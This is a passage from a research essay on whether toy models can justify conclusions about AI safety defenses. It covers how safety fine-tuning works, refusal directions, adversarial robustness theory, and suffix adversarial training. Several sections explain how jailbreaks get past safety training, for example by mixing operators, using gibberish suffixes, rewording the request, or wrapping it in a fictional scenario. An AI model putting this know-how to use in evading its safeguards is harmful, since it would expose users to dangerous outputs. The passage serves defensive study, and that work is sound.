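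Who is right matters little for deciding whether to trust a toy problem. On either view, researchers need evidence that the toy has the features the behavior depends on and that the other details can be ignored. The symmetry that bothered Lange doesn't harm predictions either. If a toy problem and a frontier model belonged to the same class, researchers could use either one to predict the behavior of the other.

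Povich also notes that renormalization shows certain details are irrelevant but doesn't explain why, or why one fluid has the required features and another lacks them. Liquid crystals often consist of rod-shaped particles, which give the fluid a preferred direction. Somebody had to study liquid crystals to learn that they therefore fall outside the class and that the ordinary equations don't describe them accurately.

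Rice (2020) argues in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* that scientists may rely on a universality class even if no one has explained why it exists, which is a weaker requirement than the original account's. His example is the Eden model of growth, which starts with one occupied square on a grid and repeatedly fills a random empty square next to an occupied one. Its inventor admitted that it only slightly resembled the growth of any complicated organism, but researchers have used it for epidemics, forest fires and cities as well as biological growth. They can justify this because mathematicians and physicists have identified a class that contains the model, along with features that matter for membership, such as growth at each spot depending only on nearby spots. Rice adds that belonging to the same class is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation, but is one way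 to justify using an unrealistic model.

### What the argument would look like for a defense

For a language model defense, an argument of this kind would have to do four things:

- **State the behavior.** "Safety training is fragile" is too vague. "A safety-trained model refuses ordinary harmful requests but answers the same requests in a form that its safety training left out" is specific enough to test.
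- **Identify the few features that produce it.**
- **Show that the other details don't matter.** These include the model's size, its data and its architecture. The best evidence would be a proof, or a procedure like renormalization that removes the details and leaves the behavior intact.
- **Check that the target has the features.**

The purple filter does the first three perfectly. It fails the fourth for weapons recipes, because a filter can't always recognize a disguised recipe from its text.

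Safety training is much harder to treat this way. Its effect depends on the model, so there is no equally short proof that size and data are irrelevant. Researchers can still study how a defense works inside a toy model, then check whether it works the same way in larger models. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did this in unusual detail.

### A toy language with unsafe combinations

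Jain and colleagues began by observing that many requests consist of an operator, such as "design", and an operand, such as "bicycle". Neither is unsafe by itself. Designing a bicycle is safe, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb isn't.

They built an artificial language with the same structure. Each request contains two operators and a string of 15 to 25 symbols. An operator replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table, as in a simple cipher, and the correct answer is the string after both replacements. The strings come from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that expands general categories into more specific ones until only symbols remain. They used four grammars in the initial training and gave each operator a different table in each, so the model had to use context.

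To define "unsafe", they divided the branches at the third level of one grammar into two groups. For strings from the first group, eight operators are safe and two are unsafe, and these numbers are reversed for the second group. A model therefore can't learn which requests to refuse from the operator or the string alone. The correct response to an unsafe request is a single fixed symbol, repeated, which stands for a refusal.

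The model had about three million parameters and six layers. Once it could carry out requests, Jain and colleagues used three methods to train copies of it to refuse the unsafe ones. Let $\ell(y)$ be the model's error in predicting a response $y$. Let $y^p$ be the preferred response to a request and $y^l$ the other response. For an unsafe request, $y^p$ is the refusal and $y^l$ is the correct answer.

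- **Supervised safety fine-tuning** minimizes $\ell(y^p)$, so the model only sees good responses.
- **Unlearning** minimizes $\ell(y^p) - \gamma\,\ell(y^l)$, which also makes the bad response less likely. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly.
- **Direct preference optimization** uses the same pairs, but measures how far the model has shifted toward $y^p$ and away from $y^l$ compared with where it started.

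The next step was to attack the model. Two of the attacks mix safe and unsafe material in one request, either in the operators or in the string, to imitate jailbreaks that give a model competing goals. A third uses an operator that never appeared in safety training but does the same thing as one that did, to imitate a harmful request in a language that safety training didn't cover. The table shows the results, in percent, at the higher of two learning rates. The last three columns give the model's accuracy at carrying out requests that contain unsafe material.

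| Method | Safe requests carried out | Unsafe requests refused | Mixed operators | Mixed strings | Unfamiliar operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.9 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct preference optimization | 98.6 | 99.6 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.8 | 99.9 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

As in the Purple Problem, models that were nearly perfect on ordinary requests failed badly under attack, but this toy problem was designed to find out why.

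### A small change that jailbreaks avoid

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Jain and colleagues compared the MLP weights before and after safety training:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}.$$

For a request that gives the layer input $a$, safety training adds $\Delta W a$ to the layer's output. This addition was close to zero for safe requests and much larger for unsafe ones. It pointed mostly in directions that the original weights couldn't produce, so the unsafe requests formed their own cluster. After direct preference optimization, 62% of the variation within that cluster lay along a single direction, compared with 12% for safe requests.

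To measure the separation, they calculated how much farther a request's internal representation $\hat a(x)$ was from the average unsafe request than from the average safe one:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert \hat a(x) - \mu_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert \hat a(x) - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert.$$

A positive value means the request looks safe. The two groups were clearly separated in the later layers, and the stronger training methods moved them farther apart.

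Successful jailbreaks ended up close to the safe requests and hardly triggered $\Delta W$, so the model carried them out. Some resemblance to safe requests is unsurprising, because Jain and colleagues examined only successful attacks. Better evidence comes from a white-box attack whose strength they varied by adding one to ten optimized vectors to the input. The more vectors they added, the closer the representation moved to the safe cluster.

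They also tested whether $\Delta W$ caused the refusals, by adding different amounts of it to the original weights:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moved the clusters apart. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss on safe requests, but it didn't do this for the other two methods.

### The checks on Llama

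Jain and colleagues then looked for the same signs in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, open models more than 2,000 times larger than the toy. They wrote about 50 safe and unsafe prompts, each with an operator and an operand, and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 500 of each kind. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat versions, which have had safety training, but not in the original Llama-2. In all 32 layers, the change in Llama-2's weights also pointed largely in directions that the original weights couldn't produce. Training had altered the representations of unsafe prompts more than those of safe ones.

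These results are encouraging but incomplete. Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training and no safety training, so the measured change combines the effects of both, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The checks used larger models, but their prompts had the same two-part structure as the toy language and were no messier. The checks also compared only safe and unsafe prompts, not jailbreaks, so the evidence that jailbreaks succeed by resembling safe requests comes only from the toy problem.

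By Batterman and Rice's standard, this shows that the models share a feature, but not that the details don't matter. The toy and the two Llamas separate safe from unsafe requests in a similar way, but nobody has shown why a model with a different size, grammar or style of refusal would have to do the same. Physicists would be in a similar position if they had measured the parabola in both the grid and the water but didn't know about renormalization. Jain and colleagues took a first step by showing that the choice among three training methods doesn't change the basic mechanism. On Rice's weaker standard, it could be enough to find the mechanism in many different models and learn where it no longer appears.

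### Later tests

The broadest test so far is by Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that includes safety training. They measured two things separately. The first was whether a simple linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests by looking at what a layer's attention or MLP added. The second was how much that addition moved the model toward refusing. For an internal state $h$, they defined

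$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of words typical of refusals, $\mathcal{C}$ is a set typical of compliance, and $z_r(h)$ is the score that word $r$ would get if the model answered straight from $h$. An MLP pushes toward refusal when it raises this number.

Part of the toy mechanism also appeared in LLMs. In all 18 pairs, post-training made the MLPs push harder toward refusal on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers typically contributed 23% of this push before post-training and 64% after, which matches the toy, where the clusters were clearest in the later layers. The main comparison gave the two versions in each pair differently formatted input, but the push was also stronger after post-training in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues tested on identical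 input.

A different part did not. The classifier could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones before post-training, mostly from attention in early layers, and post-training didn't systematically improve this. Jain and colleagues analyzed only the MLPs, so they could not see what attention contributed. They also found no clusters in the original Llama-2. This is compatible with the classifier result, because a difference along one of thousands of dimensions can be enough for a classifier and still barely affect the overall distances that $\tau$ measures.

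If a model can recognize harm without refusing, a jailbreak could work either by hiding the harm or by preventing the refusal. Weng and colleagues found signs of both in three models. Attacks that wrap a harmful request inside another task left the weakest harm signal and succeeded most often. Two methods that automatically rewrite the prompt left a stronger harm signal but still produced little push toward refusal. Gibberish strings left that push nearly at full strength and succeeded less often. The toy problem's measurements came from late layers, where the model is already preparing its answer, so both kinds of jailbreak could have landed near the safe cluster.

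*HARC* (2026) also supports a distinction between the two. It finds that the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers in five model families, and hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. An earlier result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that all jailbreaks work the same way. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether a jailbreak would succeed, leaving out one of ten attack types each time. Average accuracy on the omitted type was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing.

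The single dominant direction is probably a product of the toy's simplifications, because a model that refuses with one symbol has only one way to refuse. Real chatbots decline for many reasons and in many words, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees). *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 involves cones of up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. The toy was still partly right, since pushing a model along any of the eleven directions had similar effects on how often it refused. The 2026 paper attributes this to a core that all kinds of refusal share.

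The most direct challenge comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025). If safety training makes a small, separate change to the weights, developers might be able to protect that change when they later train the model on something else. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this on five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters. They also trained versions on safety data alone, which avoids the problem that Jain and colleagues had with Llama-2. The main directions of the safety change were not specific to safety. Later training along them made a model better at math if the data was about math, and more harmful if the data was harmful. When a fifth of the data was harmful, removing those directions from the update reduced the harm no faster than removing random ones, and it hurt math ability more.

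Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions inside the model. This may not contradict the clusters, because they compared the linear subspaces that the representations occupy, and two groups of points at opposite ends of a line occupy the same subspace but are still easy to tell apart. Their finding about the weights is harder to dismiss. At best, the change made by safety training affects only certain requests, but it isn't a separate component that developers can lock in place.

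### Models that think first

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the toy problem has no equivalent. This detail could put them outside the class, just as rod-shaped particles put a fluid outside it.

The evidence is mixed. Weng and colleagues examined six Qwen models that can reason. The harm signal remained readable throughout the chain of thought, but the MLPs pushed only weakly toward refusal until the answer began, then pushed much harder. The same jump occurred with reasoning switched off, so in this respect the chain of thought seems to delay the mechanism rather than replace it.

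Two other papers suggest that the chain of thought does more. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that whether a model refused varied much less when they held its chain of thought fixed. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. Removing the refusal directions from these models made them comply more often, but the effect was less reliable than in models that don't reason. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models with poor safety records whose internal signs of refusal stay high while they think, then drop just before they answer. Cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

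A toy model that goes straight from request to response can't lose its refusal partway through. No one in this line of work has examined a frontier model, because the experiments need access to weights and internal states that developers don't publish. The largest model that Weng and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters.

These differences matter most when someone uses the toy's explanation to decide what to repair. If jailbreaks work because the model misclassifies them as safe, the natural repair is to train it to recognize more kinds of harm. That would do little against an attack that leaves recognition intact and blocks the refusal. Weng and colleagues suggest strengthening the link from recognition to refusal, and they built a system that reads both signals before the model answers and adds a reminder to the prompt if needed. Across eight models, the system reduced the success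 rate of jailbreaks from 96% to 35%, or to 40% when it used only the recognition signal. The test was static because it used jailbreaks that had already worked on the models without the reminders.

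## How well have mathematical toy models predicted which defenses would work?

Jain and colleagues had to train their toy model to learn how it behaved. Other toy problems are simple enough to solve on paper. Researchers write down a rule that generates the data, prove what a classifier can achieve on it, and then check whether real data behaves the same way. A formula is harder to adjust after the fact than a general account of why defenses fail, so it is easier to tell whether these theories predicted a result or only explained it afterward. Of the four best-documented cases, three concern image classifiers facing small changes to their inputs, and one concerns language models.

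### One example or thirty-four

A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 learned to classify nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, suspected that the dataset was too small, and built a mathematical model in which they could prove that robustness needs more data.

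Each example in the model has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and $d$ features that contain a weak signal and a lot of noise:

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. A natural choice for the weights $w$ is the average of $yx$ over the training examples. If the attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the classifier's accuracy is

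$$\text{ordinary} = \Phi(m), \qquad \text{under attack} = \Phi\!\left(m - \frac{\varepsilon \lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma \lVert w\rVert_2}\right), \qquad m = \frac{\mu^{\top} w}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $m$ measures how well the weights line up with the true signal. The term subtracted under attack is the attacker's contribution. It is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, because the attacker moves each feature in whichever direction does harm.

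Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging $+1$ or $-1$ with noise of standard deviation 10, and the attacker can shift each feature by 0.5. That shift is a twentieth of the noise, so it would be very hard to notice in any one feature. The formulas then give these typical results:

| Labeled training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
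| 34 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

One example is enough to get 84% of ordinary cases right, but matching that accuracy under attack takes about 34. With a million features, and enough noise to keep the one-example accuracy at 84%, it takes about 230. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. They also prove that with somewhat fewer examples, no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack.

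They then trained networks on parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one, and on SVHN ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. These results agree with the theory but are a mild test of it, because the gap on CIFAR-10 had prompted the theory. The formula also doesn't give a number for real photographs, because nobody knows what $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would be for them.

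Their second model made a riskier prediction. In it, every feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, so a defender can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer value. With rounding, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. Most pixels in MNIST's images of digits are close to black or white, unlike those in CIFAR-10's photographs, so rounding should help on MNIST and do little on CIFAR-10.

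As predicted, networks with a built-in thresholding step needed far fewer images to become robust on MNIST, and the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The MNIST prediction wasn't blind, because Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that their robust digit networks learned similar thresholds. The CIFAR-10 prediction is more useful to someone choosing a defense, because it follows from the defense's dependence on pixels taking only two values, which anyone can check by looking at the data.

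### Pictures without labels

The Gaussian model also led to a new defense. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that the extra examples it calls for don't need labels. A defender can use self-training, an old technique with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled examples.
2. Use it to label a much larger set of unlabeled ones.
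3. Train the final classifier on everything.

In the worked example, a classifier trained on one labeled example is right 84% of the time. When it labels new examples, the wrong labels cancel part of the signal from the correct ones. The average still points in the right direction, but at about 68% of its full strength, so roughly 75 examples labeled this way are as useful as 34 with true labels. Carmon and colleagues prove that multiplying the number of examples by a constant is always enough to make up for the wrong labels. The amounts in their theorems differ by a factor of 72, which is much more than the example needs.

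Other researchers had already shown that training on a larger labeled dataset improved robustness. Carmon and colleagues derived a new prediction from the model, that the labels would hardly matter, and then tested it.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 unlabeled pictures to the CIFAR-10 training data, drawn from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The resulting network classified 62.5% of test images correctly under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.4% for the method it built on, which used only the labeled images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same pictures reached 96.4% on unaltered images but 0% under attack, so the extra data improved robustness only when the training method was also designed to improve it.

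SVHN allowed a cleaner test because it comes with 531,000 extra images whose labels the researchers could hide. Robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both, so the images alone provided about 96% of the gain. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), an independent paper from the same time, derived the same prediction from a simple statistical model and reported that unlabeled data gave over 95% of the improvement that labeled data did.

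Few toy problems have done this well. The prediction was new, it came before the experiments, and two teams confirmed it. It depended on two assumptions that held for these datasets. The first classifier has to be mostly right, and on CIFAR-10 it was about 96% accurate. The extra pictures also have to resemble the originals, so Carmon and colleagues used another classifier to choose them. According to their theory, irrelevant pictures would weaken the effect, though in the experiments the defense still gained some robustness when only half of the pictures were relevant.

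But the theory couldn't predict the size of the benefit, which was seven percentage points on CIFAR-10, or explain why the first 100,000 images provided about half of the gain from all 500,000. A shortage of data was also only part of the problem, since attacks still succeeded on more than a third of the test images.

### Two spheres

A second theory attributed adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a dataset of points on two spheres with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The point's distance from the center is enough to classify it perfectly, but a neural network has to learn this from examples.

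In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But an attacker who moved along the inner sphere could find a misclassified point an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is a fact about spheres that is hard to picture. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way the equator runs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface, and all of its errors form a cap around one pole, which keeps them as far as possible from everything else. The cap still has to stretch nearly to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, so most points are close to it. For any classifier with error rate $e$ in $d$ dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues show that

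$$\text{average distance to the nearest error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-e)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With $d = 500$, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Doubling the distance therefore requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 10,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to this limit.

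If real images behaved like this, defenses could make a classifier much more robust only by reducing its ordinary errors. However, adversarial training had already made image classifiers more robust without making them more accurate, as Gilmer and colleagues note. They also tested MNIST, where the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%. But they could construct a region that contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from the rest, so the geometry of MNIST would allow a classifier about five times as robust.

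The following year, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this check into a general method. For a dataset, they look for the error region that does the least harm:

$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \min_{E:\; \Pr(E)\,\ge\,\alpha} \Pr(E_\varepsilon).$$

$E$ is the region where a classifier is wrong, $\alpha$ is its ordinary error rate, and $E_\varepsilon$ is everything within the attacker's reach of $E$. Any classifier with error rate $\alpha$ fails under attack on at least a fraction $h$ of inputs, where $h$ is the smallest share of inputs that $E_\varepsilon$ can contain at that error rate. On the spheres, $h$ is large even for tiny $\alpha$. On real images $h$ has to be estimated, and researchers did this by covering the dense clusters of images with boxes and counting everything outside the boxes as errors.

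They compared the result with the classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, at about the same ordinary error rate. On MNIST, attacks succeeded against the classifier 10.70% of the time, while the best error region they found would let attacks succeed 8.28% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52.96% and 29.21%, so something other than this geometry must cause at least about 24 percentage points of the failures there.

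The close match on MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method finds one error region and a better one might exist. The true limit could therefore be well below 8.28%. When Mahloujifar and colleagues limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, attacks on the best MNIST classifier of the time succeeded on 20% of digits, while the geometry would allow a success rate of about 2%.

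The theory failed because it assumed that data spreads evenly in every direction. MNIST images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so errors can lie far out in one of the high-variance directions without being near most digits. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but the extended version also assumes that each class takes up enough space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

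Attacks don't always succeed, even on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and one of their own networks, whose design suited the task, made none after training on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reached near-perfect robustness from a modest amount of data by using the distances between points. The theorem explains why a slightly inaccurate network is fragile, but the network's design and training determine whether it keeps making errors.

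### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tried to explain this drop with a toy model in which it is unavoidable.

Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak ones that are only slightly correlated with the label. Suppose the strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and $p$ is 95%. There are also 10,000 weak features, which each average 0.03 in the direction of the label and have noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the noise in their average is only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that average to $-0.03$, which makes the classifier almost always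 wrong. The strong feature is hardly affected, because 0.06 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$.

A developer therefore has to choose between a fragile classifier that is 99.9% accurate and a sturdy one that is 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for every classifier on this data. If its ordinary error rate is $\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% can get at most 76%.

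The drop in accuracy was already known, so reproducing it is only weak evidence that the model can predict. The model's new prediction was that no amount of data would remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, a classifier trained on enough data becomes both accurate and robust. Both theorems are correct for the data they assume, so which prediction holds for photographs depends on which model's data they more closely resemble.

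Carmon and colleagues' experiment gives some support to each. Extra pictures raised ordinary and robust accuracy together, as the Gaussian model predicts. But a network trained with the same extra pictures for ordinary accuracy alone still did 6.7 percentage points better on unaltered images than the robust one. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also found a trade-off. Among 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones.

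People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognize objects accurately and small changes to pixels don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) challenged the theory in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring how far apart images of different classes are, with distance defined as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest test and training images with different labels differ by 0.22, while the usual attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.031. MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet are also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

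This matters because of a short proof. Suppose images from any two classes $i$ and $j$ are always at least $2r$ apart:

$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathcal{X}^{(i)}, \mathcal{X}^{(j)}) \ge 2r.$$

Then a classifier can measure an image's distance to each class and choose the nearest. If an attacker changes the image by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This makes the classifier perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of that size. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in these datasets. In partial support, they report that adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to existing defenses improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images in two datasets.

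However, these measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because a dataset can pass the separation test even when accuracy and robustness provably conflict for new examples from the same source. A set of 50,000 examples generated by Tsipras and colleagues' rule, with the numbers above, would pass the test by a much wider margin than CIFAR-10 does. Random noise in 10,000 features makes any two examples differ a lot in at least one feature, so even the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4, while the attacker's limit is 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets and that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images.

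Their proof also assumes that the classifier knows where every class lies. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple method always learns a perfectly accurate classifier for these problems, but that doesn't mean a robust one can be learned.

The dispute is still open. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is still about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. That gap could reflect either an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy or imperfect training methods. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues, much as Tsipras and colleagues did, that models score higher on ordinary accuracy when they use shortcuts in the data that stop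 working when conditions change. The answer depends on whether the fragile features of real photographs contain information that the sturdy ones lack. Tsipras and colleagues assumed that they do, and measuring the distance between images can't show whether that is true.

### Short attacks in training, long attacks in use

The fourth theory is about language models attacked with gibberish strings like those that broke the Purple Problem's defenses. Such strings are called suffixes when they come at the end of a prompt. Longer suffixes tend to work better but take more compute to produce, so a developer who uses adversarial training would like to train on short ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how short the training suffixes can be and still protect a model against longer ones.

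Their toy is a linear transformer, a single layer of the kind that language models stack, with the nonlinear steps removed. It receives a prompt of $N$ solved examples of a linear equation, each with $d$ input numbers, and has to solve one more. The attacker adds $M$ further examples at the end and may alter each by a limited amount, which stands in for choosing tokens from a limited vocabulary. Fu and colleagues train the model against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, attack it with $M_{\text{test}}$, and prove that its error is at most

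$$c_1 d \;+\; c_2\,\frac{d^2}{N} \;+\; c_3 N^2 \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4},$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. Only the last term depends on the lengths, and it stays the same as long as the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ does. If attacks become four times as long, the defender only has to double the length used in training. For example, a model trained on 20-token suffixes should resist 80-token attacks about as well as one trained on 5-token suffixes resists 5-token attacks, because the ratio is 0.447 in both cases.

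This is a generous reading of the theorem, which only gives an upper limit on the error. Below that limit, the real error could depend on length in some other way. The proof also replaces the training objective with one that is easier to analyze. The toy attacker only has to cause a wrong answer, while a jailbreaker needs a particular harmful one.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea on five open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They trained each on suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120. When the same search method produced both the training and attack suffixes, the attack success rate rose with the predicted ratio on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least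 30% in every experiment. That training took roughly 12 to 14 hours, compared with about 20 for 50-token suffixes.

The practical advice therefore held up, but the square root is less certain. Researchers already knew that longer suffixes make stronger attacks, and they could reasonably expect that training on longer suffixes would make a stronger defense. Any formula that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with the results. A sharper test would compare the square root with other exponents, or check whether pairs of lengths with the same ratio have the same attack success rate.

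The relationship was also much less consistent for attacks produced by other search methods. On Llama-3, the correlation was not significant for any of the four. Two of them hardly ever succeeded against most models after adversarial training, so the theory had little variation to explain. For the other two, Fu and colleagues suggest that training against a single method may not generalize well to unfamiliar ones.

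They also tested two jailbreaks that don't use suffixes on Vicuna and Qwen. In one, another language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. Against Vicuna, this succeeded 84% of the time before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. Against Qwen, the figures were 71%, 25% and 26%. The other jailbreak hides the request inside a fictional scenario, and training on 20-token suffixes reduced its success to zero on both models. So the defense helped against attacks outside the theory, but training on longer suffixes didn't help further against rewriting. The theory assumes that an attack makes only a limited change at the end of the prompt, and developers can't restrict real attackers to such changes.

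*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) presents a theory that is more useful to attackers than to defenders. It uses the mathematics of combining forecasts to improve one kind of attack, and the improvement carried over to open-weight models as large as gpt-oss-120b. The paper suggests that the same mathematics could also shift an unsafe model toward a safer one.

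## What happens to a result when realistic features are added back?

Fu and colleagues' theory of short and long suffixes assumes that an attacker only adds text at the end of a prompt. A researcher who doubts that the theory applies to other jailbreaks can drop this assumption and test the defense again. Philosophers call this de-idealization, which means replacing a model's simplifying assumptions with more realistic ones. If a result from a toy problem still holds afterward, the researcher has more reason to expect it in the target system. If the result changes, it depended on the assumption that was replaced.

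### Bohr's atom and a liter of gas

Discussions of this question usually start with a 1985 paper by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who used the term Galilean idealization for knowingly simplifying a problem to make it manageable. He argued that scientists can justify such simplifications by gradually correcting them. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses one example in detail, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld later added it, and the corrected model predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed. It also agreed with Bohr's model for a slow electron. Physicists could then see that Bohr's main results didn't depend on leaving relativity out.

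The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

$$P = \frac{nRT}{V - nb} - \frac{an^2}{V^2}.$$

Here $b$ represents the size of the molecules and $a$ their attraction. When both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-liter container at 300 kelvins, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. Correcting only for the size of the molecules raises this to 26.1 bar. Correcting for attraction as well lowers it to 22.4 bar, which is close to the true value. The first correction made the prediction worse because the two errors had partly canceled each other out. Similarly, adding a realistic attacker to a toy problem while leaving out the developer's filters could make its predictions worse.

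Scientists don't intend to correct every simplification. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) distinguishes Galilean idealization from two other kinds. In minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the core causes of a phenomenon, and adding detail wouldn't improve the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, they use several models that simplify in different ways. According to *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014), each kind has its own justification.

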